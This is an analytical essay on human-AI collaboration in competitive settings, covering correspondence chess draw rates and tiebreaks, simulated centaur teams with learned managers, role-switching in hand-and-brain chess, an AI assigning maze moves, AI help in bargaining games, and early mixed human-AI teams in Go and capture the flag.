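The results of the recent finals don't show whether the human still adds anything. Two people who copied the moves of almost perfect engines would draw, but two people who both improved on their engines would get much the same results, because chess has a wide drawing margin. In ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess*, Nickel points out that even an extra bishop or knight may not be enough to win an ending. A human who slightly improves a position therefore still gets half a point, unless the opponent makes further mistakes.

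In 2021 the federation invited the statistician Mark Glickman to replace its rating system because the ratings of elite players had almost stopped changing. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between top-rated players end in draws. In 149,731 games from 2016 to 2022 between players whose ratings differed by exactly 50 points, the odds of a draw rose strongly with the players' average rating and levelled off slightly at the top.

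The older system counted a draw as half a win. Glickman's model gives draws a separate probability that depends on the players' strength. For two players of equal strength θ, and leaving aside White's advantage, a draw is e^(β₀ + β₁θ) times as likely as a win for either player. The constant β₀ sets how common draws are in general, and a positive β₁ makes them more common as θ rises. The new system, which the federation adopted in 2023, can get more information from a draw between unequal players, but if two equally strong players always draw, their results cannot show whether their strength comes from their own work, their engines or their hardware.

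Lower-rated players draw far less often than the elite, although the rules let them use the same engines. This is some evidence that a laptop and a free program are not enough to draw with a grandmaster. The difference may not come from chess judgement. Glickman thinks higher-rated players are more likely to use strong engine analysis, and Edwards has two servers that together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. Patience and careful data entry could also explain part of the gap.

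A direct test would pit human-engine teams against engines playing without human help, on the same hardware and with the same number of days per move. Draws would make this test slow. Suppose a team wins five of every 100 games against such engines, loses one and draws 94. It wins five times as often as it loses, but scores only 52%. If the games are independent, the team would need to play about 140 of them before the 95% margin of error shrank to two percentage points, the size of its lead over an even score. A world championship final gives each player 16 games and takes two years or more.

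Judging the quality of the moves, as Regan did for freestyle, would not easily solve this problem. In the Osipov game, an engine would have found no error in any of a dozen different moves, so a human who picked the one that fitted a plan would have scored no better than one who picked among them at random.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a player decides. The federation's rule against holding several accounts covers those "run manually and/or automatically", so its officials evidently consider automated play possible. A player who always submits the engine's first choice has the same formal authority as Edwards and may well draw as many games.

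### New tiebreaks and unbalanced openings

The federation and its members have looked for ways to separate the players again. ICCF (2025) introduced an optional tiebreak called the "prediction criterion", which favours the player who was better at predicting opponents' moves. The organiser decides which move the predictions start counting from. The German federation's news page, *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (BdF, 2025), lists the Janko Bohak Memorial, an open tournament that uses this tiebreak.

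Such predictions could also be evidence about effective authority. If players can nearly always predict the next move using their own engines, the engines or the position probably leave the opponent little to decide. Frequent wrong predictions would be harder to interpret, since the opponent might have followed a personal plan, used a different engine or picked at random among equal moves.

A second approach is to score draws differently. Draws now make up around 98% of games in many tournaments, according to Nickel (2025), *Not all draws are the same*. In a 2015 open letter, Nickel proposed that some draws should earn three quarters of a point, for example when one side is a piece up against a bare king. A survey on the idea appears in Nickel, *How many points should you get for a draw?*. He later organised a test of a related system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist.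 The test started on 15 November 2025 and has 13 players and 78 games. A win earns five points and a loss none. In a draw, the player with more material gets three points and the other gets one, or each gets two if the material is equal. The organisers use these points to break ties.

A finer scoring scale could reveal small advantages that ordinary results hide. If certain players regularly finished their draws with extra material against opponents who have similar computers, that would suggest the teams are not all equally good. But one reader objects that extra material does not always mean a better position, and that players may avoid sacrifices because they would score less if the game were drawn. The change would also give humans a new job, at least until somebody adapts an engine to the new scoring. Programmers designed current engines to win or draw under the usual rules, so a player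 who knows when to settle for an extra pawn might gain an advantage.

The federation is also trying openings that already favour one side. Tansel Turgut, one of the ten joint champions of the 33rd final, proposed the idea with Gareth Yeo of Wales. The positions come from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which uses them to keep engines from drawing every game (Bokar, 2025, *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration*). The trial began on 1 September 2025 under the standard time limit (ICCF, 2025). It is unrated, but the federation may later let such events count towards titles.

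Preset openings remove one of the human's main jobs, choosing an opening that suits the opponent and the engines, and so isolate what the human does after the game begins. One participant, Harvey Williamson, expects that 99% of the games will not be draws, according to his post in Jouni Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025). If he is right and the favoured side wins nearly every time, the results will mostly reflect the opening and reveal no more about the players than a series of draws would. The useful positions would be those on the border between a win and a draw, where a slightly better plan or defence could change the result. Even there, a difference between two teams could come from their hardware, so the trial would still need an engine-only entry to show what the humans contributed.

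### Programs that choose between engines

Software can now do the human's job of choosing between engines. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes this as the human's usual role in freestyle chess, and argues that engines have long been too strong for a human to help in that way. It quotes a Wired report on a program by Tom Zahavy and colleagues that combines up to ten AI systems. They started from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and trained these systems for different strategies. When one approach fails, the program switches to another.

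The combined system played better than AlphaZero alone and also did better on Penrose puzzles, positions that conventional chess programs may evaluate incorrectly. So choosing among different AI players can improve on a single one without any human involvement. The members still propose moves, but a program now chooses among them.

This weakens the argument that a human is needed to decide which engine to trust. It does not show that the program chooses better than a person would, because the reported comparison is only with AlphaZero, not with a human who could consult the same ten systems. It also doesn't cover all of Edwards's work, since he looked for moves that his engines had rejected. Comparing a human's choices with the program's would require giving both the same proposals and counting how often each picks the better one.

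## Simulated chess partnerships: choosing between two partners' moves

A simulation allows this kind of comparison because the experimenter can give the same two proposals to different choosers. Inspired by the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated a team of two neural networks in *Modeling the Centaur*. Maia learned chess only from human games, and the version they used has a rating of about 1900, which is strong for an amateur. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself. Each network looks at the position once and proposes a move, without searching ahead.

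If Maia and Leela propose the same move, the team plays it. If they differ, a "manager" picks one of the two moves. If the manager has no preference, the team plays one of them at random. The opponent is always a version of Stockfish.

A freestyle player both proposed moves and decided whose move to play. In the simulation, Maia proposes human-like moves and a separate manager chooses between the partners' moves, so Shoresh and Loewenstein could change the manager without changing the players.

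### The definitions

A policy is a rule that gives a move for every position. Write π₁(s) for Maia's move in position s and π₂(s) for Leela's. The manager M picks player 1 or player 2, and the team plays that player's move:

π_team(s) = π_k(s), where k = M(s) or k = M(s, π₁(s), π₂(s))

A manager of the form M(s) receives only the position, so it delegates the move to one partner. A manager of the longer form also receives the partners' two proposed moves and chooses one.

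A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If Q(s) is the expected score of a game that starts from opening position s, and E is the average over all the openings, the team achieves synergy when

E[Q_team(s)] > max(E[Q_Maia(s)], E[Q_Leela(s)])

The team only has to beat the partner with the better average. A manager able to identify which partner suits each opening could do this by letting that partner play the whole game.

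### Four managers

The random manager tosses a coin at each disagreement.

The expert manager is a stronger chess program, Stockfish 14. It evaluates both proposed moves and picks the one it rates higher. Shoresh and Loewenstein ran it at search depths of 1, 3, 5 and 15 to see how much additional chess skill would help.

The trained manager learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with results as the reward. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the researchers continued the game twice, once with each move. The current version of the manager chose between the partners' moves for the rest of both games, and the two results became training data for the next version. This manager receives only the position, not the proposed moves. If it had received the moves, it might have learned to play chess itself, and the experiment would no longer have tested whether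 it could judge the players.

The fourth manager approximates an oracle. When the partners disagree, it simulates the rest of the game after each move, with the stronger partner playing against the actual opponent program, and picks the move that led to the better result. No manager could do this in a real game, because it requires knowing how the opponent will reply. A full oracle would also examine every later choice between the partners, so this manager's score is a lower bound on what perfect management could achieve.

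### Scores over 1,000 games

For the main test, Shoresh and Loewenstein chose a Leela network of nearly the same strength as Maia. The Maia-Leela team played 500 openings as both White and Black against Stockfish 11 at search depth 1.

| Who chose the moves | Score | Gain over Maia alone | Share of the near-oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | | |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | | |
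| Expert manager, depth 1 | 0.4775 | 0.078 | 20% |
| Expert manager, best result at greater depth | 0.501 | 0.102 | 25% |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 | 0.144 | 36% |
| Near-oracle | 0.799 | 0.400 | 100% |

The random manager scored between Maia and Leela, so mixing two styles of play did not help by itself. The expert and the trained manager both scored higher than either Maia or Leela alone.

The paper reports that the trained manager was significantly better than the expert. The advantage is clear over the expert at depth 1 but less clear over the best expert, which was 0.0425 behind. If the games are independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference could be as large as 0.044.

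### Why a stronger expert gains little

At depth 15, the expert would score 0.942 against this opponent if it could play its own moves. As a manager, it never scored much above 0.50. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a manager can only pick between two moves and both may be bad. But the near-oracle picked from the same two players' moves and scored 0.799.

According to Shoresh and Loewenstein, the expert errs because it judges each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Suppose Maia proposes a sacrifice and Leela a quiet exchange. Playing alone, the expert would score 95% after the sacrifice, because it would find the difficult follow-up, and 80% after the exchange. Maia and Leela would usually miss the follow-up, so the team would score 35% after the sacrifice and 55% after the exchange. The expert picks the sacrifice, even though the exchange is better for the team.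 Searching more deeply gives it a better estimate of its own chances, but doesn't correct its mistake about who will play the next moves.

They call this the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know more to overestimate what others know. The trained manager avoids the problem because it learned from games the team itself finished.

The experiment does not test this explanation directly, but *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for it. In that paper's games, each side had a strong engine and a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100. Before every move, a coin toss decided which of the two would play it, and they could not consult each other. One side's strong engine was Leela. The other side's looked two turns ahead and accounted for the chance that a weak player would make the next move.

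The side with the engine that planned for its partner scored 66.5%, although that engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Its own moves reduced its winning probability by 1.37 percentage points on average, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's weak partner lost 4.21. Some of this difference came from traps for the other side's weak player, which would matter less against a single strong opponent.

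### When one partner is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger Leela networks. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. In the most evenly matched team, the trained manager and the expert both still achieved synergy, but this time the expert did better. Neither achieved synergy in the other two teams. The near-oracle still achieved considerable synergy in all three.

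If Maia stands for a person whose skill stays the same while the AI improves, this team keeps its roles but loses its advantage.

The near-oracle seldom chose the weaker partner's move, yet it scored far more than the stronger partner alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that most of the gain comes from a small number of decisions, which would explain why the other managers failed to find them. Suppose the partners disagree 30 times in a game and the weaker one's move is better only once. A manager that chooses the weaker partner's move 90% of the time when it is better and 10% of the time when it is not will, on average, choose it correctly 0.9 times per game and wrongly 2.9 times. The team gains only if a correct choice helps more than about three times as much as a wrong one hurts.

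The inference is plausible but uncertain, because the near-oracle finishes every trial game with the stronger partner. The authors acknowledge that this may bias it towards that partner's moves.

### Possible and achieved synergy

The trained manager captured 36% of the near-oracle's gain in the equal team, but even a better manager might not be able to capture the rest. If the programs always play the same move in the same position, the near-oracle can win by repeating the moves of any trial game that ended in a win. Until it finds such a game, each disagreement gives it another chance. If each trial had an independent 40% chance of winning, three trials would find a win 78% of the time, even with no knowledge of each partner's strengths. Trials from similar positions are not independent, but a game can contain many disagreements. So 0.799 may be far more than a manager could achieve without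 knowing the opponent's replies, even though it is a lower bound for an all-knowing manager.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured the same gap with real people. They used separate questions with known answers, so there was no opponent to foresee. On 952 test questions, the majority answer of a few lay people was right 49.9% of the time, and GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, was right 68.9% of the time. On 85 questions the people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect manager would have scored 77.8%. The best rule, which used the people's answer when they were confident and the AI was not, scored 69.3%. That is about four more right answers than the AI alone, out of a possible 85, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

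The rule gave only 9 of those 85 questions to the people. It relied on the AI's confidence, which averaged 65% on the 85 questions but only 52% on questions that the people also got wrong. Low confidence was therefore a better sign that a question was hard for everyone than that people could answer it. Even with the best cut-off for the AI's confidence, chosen with hindsight, the team would have scored only 69.5%. Many questions were multiple choice, so some of the 85 right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no manager could have predicted.

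### Who should decide who decides

In the simulation, the trained manager decides which partner makes each disputed move without seeing what either proposes, while the expert chooses between the proposed moves. The results suggest that being the best at a task is a poor reason to put someone in charge of dividing it up. Dividing it well requires predicting how these particular partners will perform after each decision, and a much stronger player may misjudge that.

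An expert manager that would score 0.942 by itself should not be choosing between two players who score less than 0.40. The team meets the formal definition of synergy only because that definition compares the team with its two players and not with its manager. A separate manager makes sense when it could not do the task better alone, or when a rule requires that one of the partners make the decision.

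A manager still seems to need some knowledge of the task. Shoresh and Loewenstein examined the trained manager's network and found that its attention was stronger on pieces than on empty squares, and stronger on attacked pieces than on other pieces, although nobody had taught it how pieces move. Its attention was not especially strong on the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's moves, so the manager was probably not predicting those moves and comparing them. Attention is only indirect evidence of what a network uses, but this pattern fits a manager that recognises types of position in which one partner does better.

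These types are hard to describe. On average, the trained manager chose Maia later in the game than it chose Leela. The team was also further ahead in material when the manager chose Maia, by an average of 5.5 points compared with one point for Leela, on the traditional scale where a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine. The manager may therefore have favored Maia for finishing games that were already going well. But each of these differences was small. A second network given only such features scored 0.47, still enough for synergy, while a simple weighted sum of them always chose the same partner. A person in the manager's role could not get the same result from a short list of rules and might have to learn by working with the partners, as Nielsen did with Rybka.

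The chess simulation doesn't show whether the manager should be a person or a program, because all its managers were programs and the researchers decided which one to put in charge. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues ran experiments with real people and found that the joint result improved when the AI delegated work to humans, but not when humans delegated work to the AI.

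### Limits of the simulation

Maia only approximates a human player. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, found that the original Maia models predicted 51.6% of players' moves in fast online games, while their own newer model, Maia-3, predicted 57.1%. No model could reach 100%, since people play different moves in the same position, but the original Maia also takes only the current position as input, not the moves that led to it. It is therefore a poor substitute for someone like Edwards, who pursued a plan for dozens of moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein checked whether Maia stayed human-like in the positions that the team reached. It still favoured captures, checks and castling more than Leela did, as people tend to, but it was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards.

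The gain may not depend on having a human-like partner, and it may be enough for the partners to differ, whatever the source of the difference. Shoresh and Loewenstein report no comparison team of two self-trained networks, and the program by Zahavy and colleagues improved on AlphaZero by combining only such systems. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) instead combines networks that each imitate one grandmaster, with a learned component that weights their contributions according to the position. The combination did better against Stockfish than any of the individual networks.

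The partners also cannot talk to each other or work on a position together. The manager can only choose between the moves they propose, so if both propose the same bad move, the team plays it. Freestyle and correspondence players were not limited in this way, as Edwards's bishop move against Lobanov shows, so the simulation may underestimate what a team can do.

The lack of search has the opposite effect, because it makes Leela weak enough to be Maia's equal, but the engines that freestyle and correspondence players consulted could calculate for minutes or days. For the real managers, synergy had already disappeared by the time Leela was about as strong as Stockfish 14 at search depth 7, which is far weaker than a modern engine at full strength.

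Finally, the trained manager learned to handle one pair of players against one opponent, and such knowledge can be narrow. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, engines trained to work with one of these partners lost when paired with the other. A manager that has learned when to trust an AI system may therefore have to relearn this after the system is updated, even if the update improves it.

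## Experiments in which the division of control is chosen during the task

The managers in the chess simulation divided the work but played no moves themselves. In practice, one of the partners often has to divide the work and also do part of it. Three experiments with people have studied this. In one, chess players chose their own role on every turn. In another, an AI assigned each move in a maze to itself or to a person. In the third, people bargaining over chips decided each turn whether to use an AI.

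### Choosing a role on every move

In hand-and-brain chess, two players share one side of the board. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses which piece of that type to move and where. Players normally keep the same role for the whole game. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 players chose their role on every turn, and the human-like chess engine Maia took the other role.

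Maia played at a fixed rating of 1500, the level of an intermediate club player. The researchers told the players that their partner was an AI, but not which engine it was or how strong it was. After practising in four set positions, each player played one full game with White against a computer opponent rated close to their own level. A webcam tracked where the players looked, and a researcher interviewed them afterwards about why they had chosen each role.

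The players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves, or 35%. They used both roles about equally, playing the hand on 609 moves and the brain on 558. Their teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four, scoring 71% against opponents meant to be their equals. This suggests augmentation but doesn't establish it, because the players always had White and never played the same opponents alone. Maia did not play those opponents alone either, so the experiment cannot show synergy.

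Moves after a switch were weaker. The researchers compared 992 turns, 341 of them with a switch, excluding first moves and positions that were already won or lost. By Stockfish's evaluation, the team lost an average of 0.79 pawns per move when the player had just switched and 0.60 when the player had not. After adjusting for differences between players, the loss was an estimated 29% larger after a switch (p = 0.005).

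The switch itself may have caused the weaker play. One player complained that being the brain meant "double thinking", since he had to choose a piece and also predict what the AI would do with it. Choosing a role also leaves less time to think about the move. But players may also switch when they are already in difficulty, in which case they might have played a weak move in either role.

Nargund and colleagues tested for this with a fragility score, which rates from 0 to 1 how critical a position is. They found no significant difference in fragility before the players chose a role (p = 0.126). This is weak evidence that the positions were equally hard, because their best estimate is that positions before a switch were 19% more fragile, with a 95% interval from 5% less fragile to 49% more. An earlier version of the study, with only eight players, did report a significant difference in complexity.

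Fragility also describes the position, not how hard a particular player finds it. Several players said they took the hand role when they faced too many options and wanted the AI to narrow them down. Before a switch, their gaze moved more widely over the board. They also seem to have thought for longer, about seven seconds compared with six, judging by the number of one-second samples the researchers took from each kind of turn. These findings are consistent with players already being unsure what to do.

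The researchers also trained a program to predict switches from the position, the player's gaze, the clock and the player's earlier choices, and tested it on players whose data it had not seen. It scored 0.56 on a measure that combines how many switches it predicted with how many of its predictions of a switch were correct, compared with 0.39 for random guessing. At the threshold they chose, about half of its predictions of a switch were correct. The position alone gave a score of 0.51, and gaze and timing alone gave 0.42.

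So something about the position is associated with switching, even if the fragility score doesn't capture it. I expect hard positions explain at least part of the weaker play, but the study cannot separate their effect from the effect of switching itself.

In a better-controlled test, players would ask to switch and the experimenters would grant a random half of the requests. If moves were just as weak after refused requests as after granted ones, the switch itself would not be the cause.

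### How much control the brain has

Many players thought the brain, who names the piece, had more control. Before the game, 13 of the 21 said they would rather be the brain if their partner was weaker or about as strong, and 14 preferred to be the hand if their partner was stronger. One player moved towards being the brain after the AI lost him a knight, in order to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another chose to be the brain when in check because so few pieces could move, and naming a piece type decides the move if only one legal move fits it.

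The hand role made some players uneasy because the AI could name a piece to move but not explain its plan. They had to guess the reason for its choice, and one said this led to second-guessing. The same player said that as the brain, you could "have some idea in your head and watch it probably get executed".

Hamade and colleagues had engines play hand-and-brain chess. Leela beats the 1100-rated version of Maia in almost every ordinary game. When Leela only named the piece type and this Maia chose the move, the pair scored about 60% against a Maia playing alone. Most of Leela's advantage disappeared because the weaker partner made the final choice.

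When naming a piece type led Maia to the move the brain had in mind, the team's winning chances were 4 to 6 percentage points better than after the move Maia would otherwise have played. When Maia moved the right type of piece in the wrong way, they were 1 to 2 points worse. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, whom Hamade and colleagues cite, says that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often passes over the best move for one that suits his partner. The brain can rule out some disastrous moves, but its plan still depends on which moves the hand can find.

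Players also used the choice of role to learn about Maia. One took the hand role when a piece was under attack, to see whether Maia would choose to move it. Others changed their approach after one or two bad moves, and one became convinced Maia was deliberately playing worse as the game went on. Maia's rating was fixed throughout, so these changes in control followed the players' impressions of Maia, not changes in its ability.

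### An AI that assigns every move

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the AI assign roles. A language model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze with one exit. Only one figure could move per turn. The team had to get either figure to the exit in as few turns as possible, with a limit of ten.

On each turn, the model could either move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without recommending a direction. The person could ignore a recommendation but could not take a turn that the model had kept. The model received a description of the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

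The researchers varied who was closer to the exit by changing the starting positions. In a third of the games the model's figure was five steps away and the person's was seven, in another third it was the other way round, and in the rest both were five steps away. The model's instructions did not mention who was closer, or even that its teammate was human.

Li and colleagues first tested each model alone on 50 mazes. They then ran 40 team games for each combination of model and starting arrangement, 480 in all. The table shows how often each model solved a maze alone within ten turns, and how often it gave the first move of a team game to the person.

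| Model | Solved alone | Person moves first: model closer | Person moves first: equal routes | Person moves first: person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person when the person had the shorter route and almost never otherwise. Command R, an older model, instead gave the person the first move more often when the routes were equal than when the person had the shorter route.

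This difference doesn't show up in a simple count of how often each AI turned to its human partner. Averaged over the three arrangements, Command R gave away 42.5% of first moves and GPT 5.6 Sol 27.5%. Command R's higher rate is not evidence that it was the more cooperative partner, because it involved people regardless of whether they were well placed to help.

The result does not establish that greater ability makes a model better at assigning work, because there were only four models and they differed in more than their skill at mazes. There is reason to expect a connection in this task, though, because a model has to work out both routes to know who is closer, and a model that cannot find its own way out will probably misjudge the other route too.

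The four human players were authors of the paper. They knew what it was testing, and each played 120 games built from the same ten maze seeds, so they may have learned the layouts despite their limited view. The teams' results are therefore a less reliable guide to how other people would do. The players' knowledge matters much less for the first decisions, because the model made those before its partner had done anything. But the 40 first decisions in each cell of the table came from only about ten starting positions, each used once per player.

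### A recommendation with every handover

No model handed over the first move without recommending a direction. Later in the games, handovers without a recommendation made up at most about 3% of turns for any model and starting arrangement. The person therefore had formal authority over the direction, but the model had already proposed one and knew far more about the maze. The person's position was close to that of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, except that the better-informed partner also decided when to ask the other.

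Following a capable model was usually sensible. In games where the person started closer, 97% of the directions that Qwen proposed and 93% of those from GPT 5.6 Sol brought the chosen figure nearer to the exit, compared with 47% of those from Command R. Li and colleagues logged whether the person followed or overrode each recommendation, but they mainly analyse the models' choices. Without knowing how often people overrode the models, it is hard to tell how much effective authority they had.

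When the person started five steps from the exit and the model's figure started seven steps away, the model alone would have needed at least seven turns. Teams with Qwen averaged 5.2 turns and teams with GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 5.5, so both were faster on average than the AI could have been alone. It is unknown whether they were also faster than the person alone, because nobody played without the model's advice.

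This lead came from where the person was standing, not from better play. It would remain even if the model improved, because a more skilled model could not shorten a seven-step route. When the routes were equally long or the model was closer, the team could at best match a perfect model playing alone, and GPT 5.6 Sol was already perfect in the solo test.

With Command R, teams finished 45% of games when the person was closer to the exit and 17.5% when the model was. The model did not give the person more of the moves when the person was closer, so better assignment of moves does not explain the higher rate. A person who starts closer to the exit may need less help.

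### Adviser, coach or delegate

In the maze, everybody could in principle agree on who should move. Bargaining is less clear-cut because each person has their own interests and a good offer depends on what others will accept. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 243 people who bargained in groups of three. Each player had chips in several colours and a private value for each colour. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the game picked one of them at random to make the trade.

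A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus for increasing the value of their chips. The researchers measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible. Every group played three games in random order, and each game offered one kind of help:

- An adviser recommended an offer or a response, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
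- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not change or veto it.

All three used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On each turn, players decided privately whether to use the help available in that game. The other players could not see whether an offer came from a person or an AI. For comparison, the researchers had results from 72 groups of people who had played without AI in an earlier experiment, and from simulated games in which the AI played all three sides.

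| Who played | Share of possible gain | Players who preferred this help |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 53.7% | |
| People with an adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| People with a coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| People with a delegate | 62.1% | 19% |
| AI only | 59.5% | |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. The adviser was the most popular kind of help, but players who had it did hardly better than those playing without AI, and players who had the delegate did best.

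The evidence for the delegate's advantage is suggestive at most. The delegate groups' lead over the people-only groups would be significant if it were the only comparison (p = 0.033), but the researchers compared three kinds of help with the same baseline, which makes a false positive more likely. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.10. The people-only groups also came from an earlier study, so other differences between the two sets of players could have contributed to the lead. The delegate groups' lead over the AI-only games, 2.6 percentage points, is well within the margin of error and does not establish synergy.

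### Why the delegate groups may have done better

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". With an adviser, players asked for help on 55% of their offers. They sent about 71% of the recommended offers unchanged, and when they did change one, they reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it. Coaching had less effect. Only 31% of players changed an offer after hearing the coach's comments, and 96% of the time players kept their original decision to accept or decline.

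If players asked the adviser for help on 55% of offers and sent 71% of those recommendations unchanged, the AI's own offer went out roughly 39% of the time, compared with 48.5% with the delegate. The two arrangements gave players very different formal authority, but the AI's effective authority over offers differed by only about ten percentage points.

A further problem for the explanation is that what people did to the AI's offers accounts for little of the difference in joint gain per completed trade between adviser and delegate games. Trades that began with AI help produced nearly the same joint gain with an adviser (3.20 per trade) as with a delegate (3.29), and there were about as many of them (158 and 160). The difference was larger for trades that began with offers people made without help, which produced 2.68 per trade in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. If those trades had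 produced only 2.68 in delegate games too, the average across all trades there would have been 2.96, almost the same as the 2.94 in adviser games.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good offers improved trading for everyone, including people who did not use it. But adviser games contained about as many good AI-assisted trades, and these did not improve the unaided offers there. The researchers acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have preferred to play by hand when the only alternative was to give up control completely. They also point to time pressure, since the AI took over ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, and players with an adviser or coach then had to read its answer and act on it. Some may have made a hurried offer of their own instead.

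Individual players had no clear reason to delegate more. In delegate games, players who never used the AI for an offer gained slightly more on average than those who used it at least once. Across all games, players who used the AI for more of their offers did not gain significantly more or less.

### Why people keep control

Players who preferred the adviser often mentioned control. One liked its help with strategy but added, "I also like that I still have full control." These players may have valued control for its own sake, or they may not have known that the AI outperformed people, because the researchers deliberately did not tell them.

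In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate, but they revised that belief only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Someone whose estimate should have risen from 60% to 70% would have moved to about 65%. People who learn this slowly may keep doing work they would delegate if they knew how accurate the AI was.

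But better information might not be enough. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) covers 392 trials in which people could reject an AI's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate fully. They delegated fully in only 12% of trials. Even when they reported high trust in the AI, they kept control 79% of the time. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguished between how much work an AI should do and who should make the important decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for the experience itself.

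How often people used the AI also varied with the type of decision. In the bargaining games, they used it for around half of their offers but only about 27% of their responses to other people's offers. They kept using it at a fairly steady rate for offers during a game, but used it less over time for responses. Accepting or declining an offer is simpler than designing a trade, and players may have learned quickly that they could do it alone.

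### Who had the power to assign roles

The chess players could change roles on every turn, but they could not make a whole move alone or leave one entirely to Maia. In a delegate game, the bargainers could make a whole move alone or leave it to the delegate, but the researchers decided which kind of help each game offered. Nobody chose between an adviser and a delegate during play, so the evidence that people preferred the adviser comes from a survey. In the maze, the model determined who moved, and the person could not claim a turn or pass one back.

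The AI's assignments in the maze seem better than people's assignments in chess, which agrees with the experiments of Fügener and colleagues, where only delegation by the AI improved the joint result. But the two games differ too much to attribute the contrast to who was in charge. The model had the full layout of the maze and could work out the right assignment by counting steps. The chess players did not know how strong their partner was, and even someone who judged the position well could not have calculated which role would produce the better move.

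A fairer comparison would swap these advantages, so that in the maze the person had the full map and assigned the moves while the model saw only its surroundings. If people then assigned moves as selectively as the three capable models did, the advantage would come from having the map. If they kept too many moves for themselves, as the preference for control in the other experiments might suggest, better information alone would not be enough to make people good at dividing up the work.

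## Competitive play outside chess: a quiz tournament and earlier mixed teams

People who compete alongside an AI system have good reason to divide the work well, because a bad division can lose them the game. In two well-known early cases, though, the rules fixed the division.

### Pair Go and capture the flag

In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player of the board game Go, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. For the same event, DeepMind (2017) had announced a game of "Pair Go", in which two Chinese professionals would play each other, each with a copy of AlphaGo as a teammate. The professional and the program took turns making their side's moves. According to CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017), the teammates could not discuss their plans.

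Each partner therefore had full control of half the team's moves and no say in the rest. After about 30 stones, both professionals, Gu Li and Lian Xiao, began to hesitate for long periods because AlphaGo was playing moves that broke with tradition and they had to continue plans they did not understand. Lian used up his hour and had to make every later move within a minute. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) describes partners who agreed with each other's moves and were only occasionally surprised. The association adapted that account from DeepMind's own website, so CGTN's may be more candid.

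The partners shared the decision about when to resign. After move 198 Gu's AlphaGo proposed resigning, but Gu refused, and their side resigned only after move 220. Google (2017) reports that Lian's side won. Both sides had the same program, so the result does not show whether either human helped. The humans probably made their teams weaker than AlphaGo alone, since five top professionals who consulted each other lost to AlphaGo that same day.

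Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, made a proper comparison of human, machine and mixed teams. They trained AI agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams have five minutes to take the other side's flag and carry it back to their own base as often as they can. The agents learned by playing about 450,000 games with and against each other. Then 40 people with experience of such games played seven games each, in teams the researchers drew at random from people and agents. The players did not know who was human, and they could not talk to each other.

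Pairs of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then with a probability of 5%. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reports that mixed pairs captured more flags on average than human pairs. So a person did better with an agent as a partner, but an agent would have done far better with another agent, which is augmentation without synergy. The 5% figure cannot be based on many games, however.

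The researchers' team version of the Elo scale adds up the ratings of each team's members and gives a team with a lead of D points a winning probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). If a mixed pair beats two agents 5% of the time, replacing one agent with a person lowers the team's rating by about 511 points. Replacing both would lower it by 1,023, and two people would win about three games in 1,000 against two agents. This calculation assumes that each player's contribution is the same with any partner, so it leaves out any gain from working well together.

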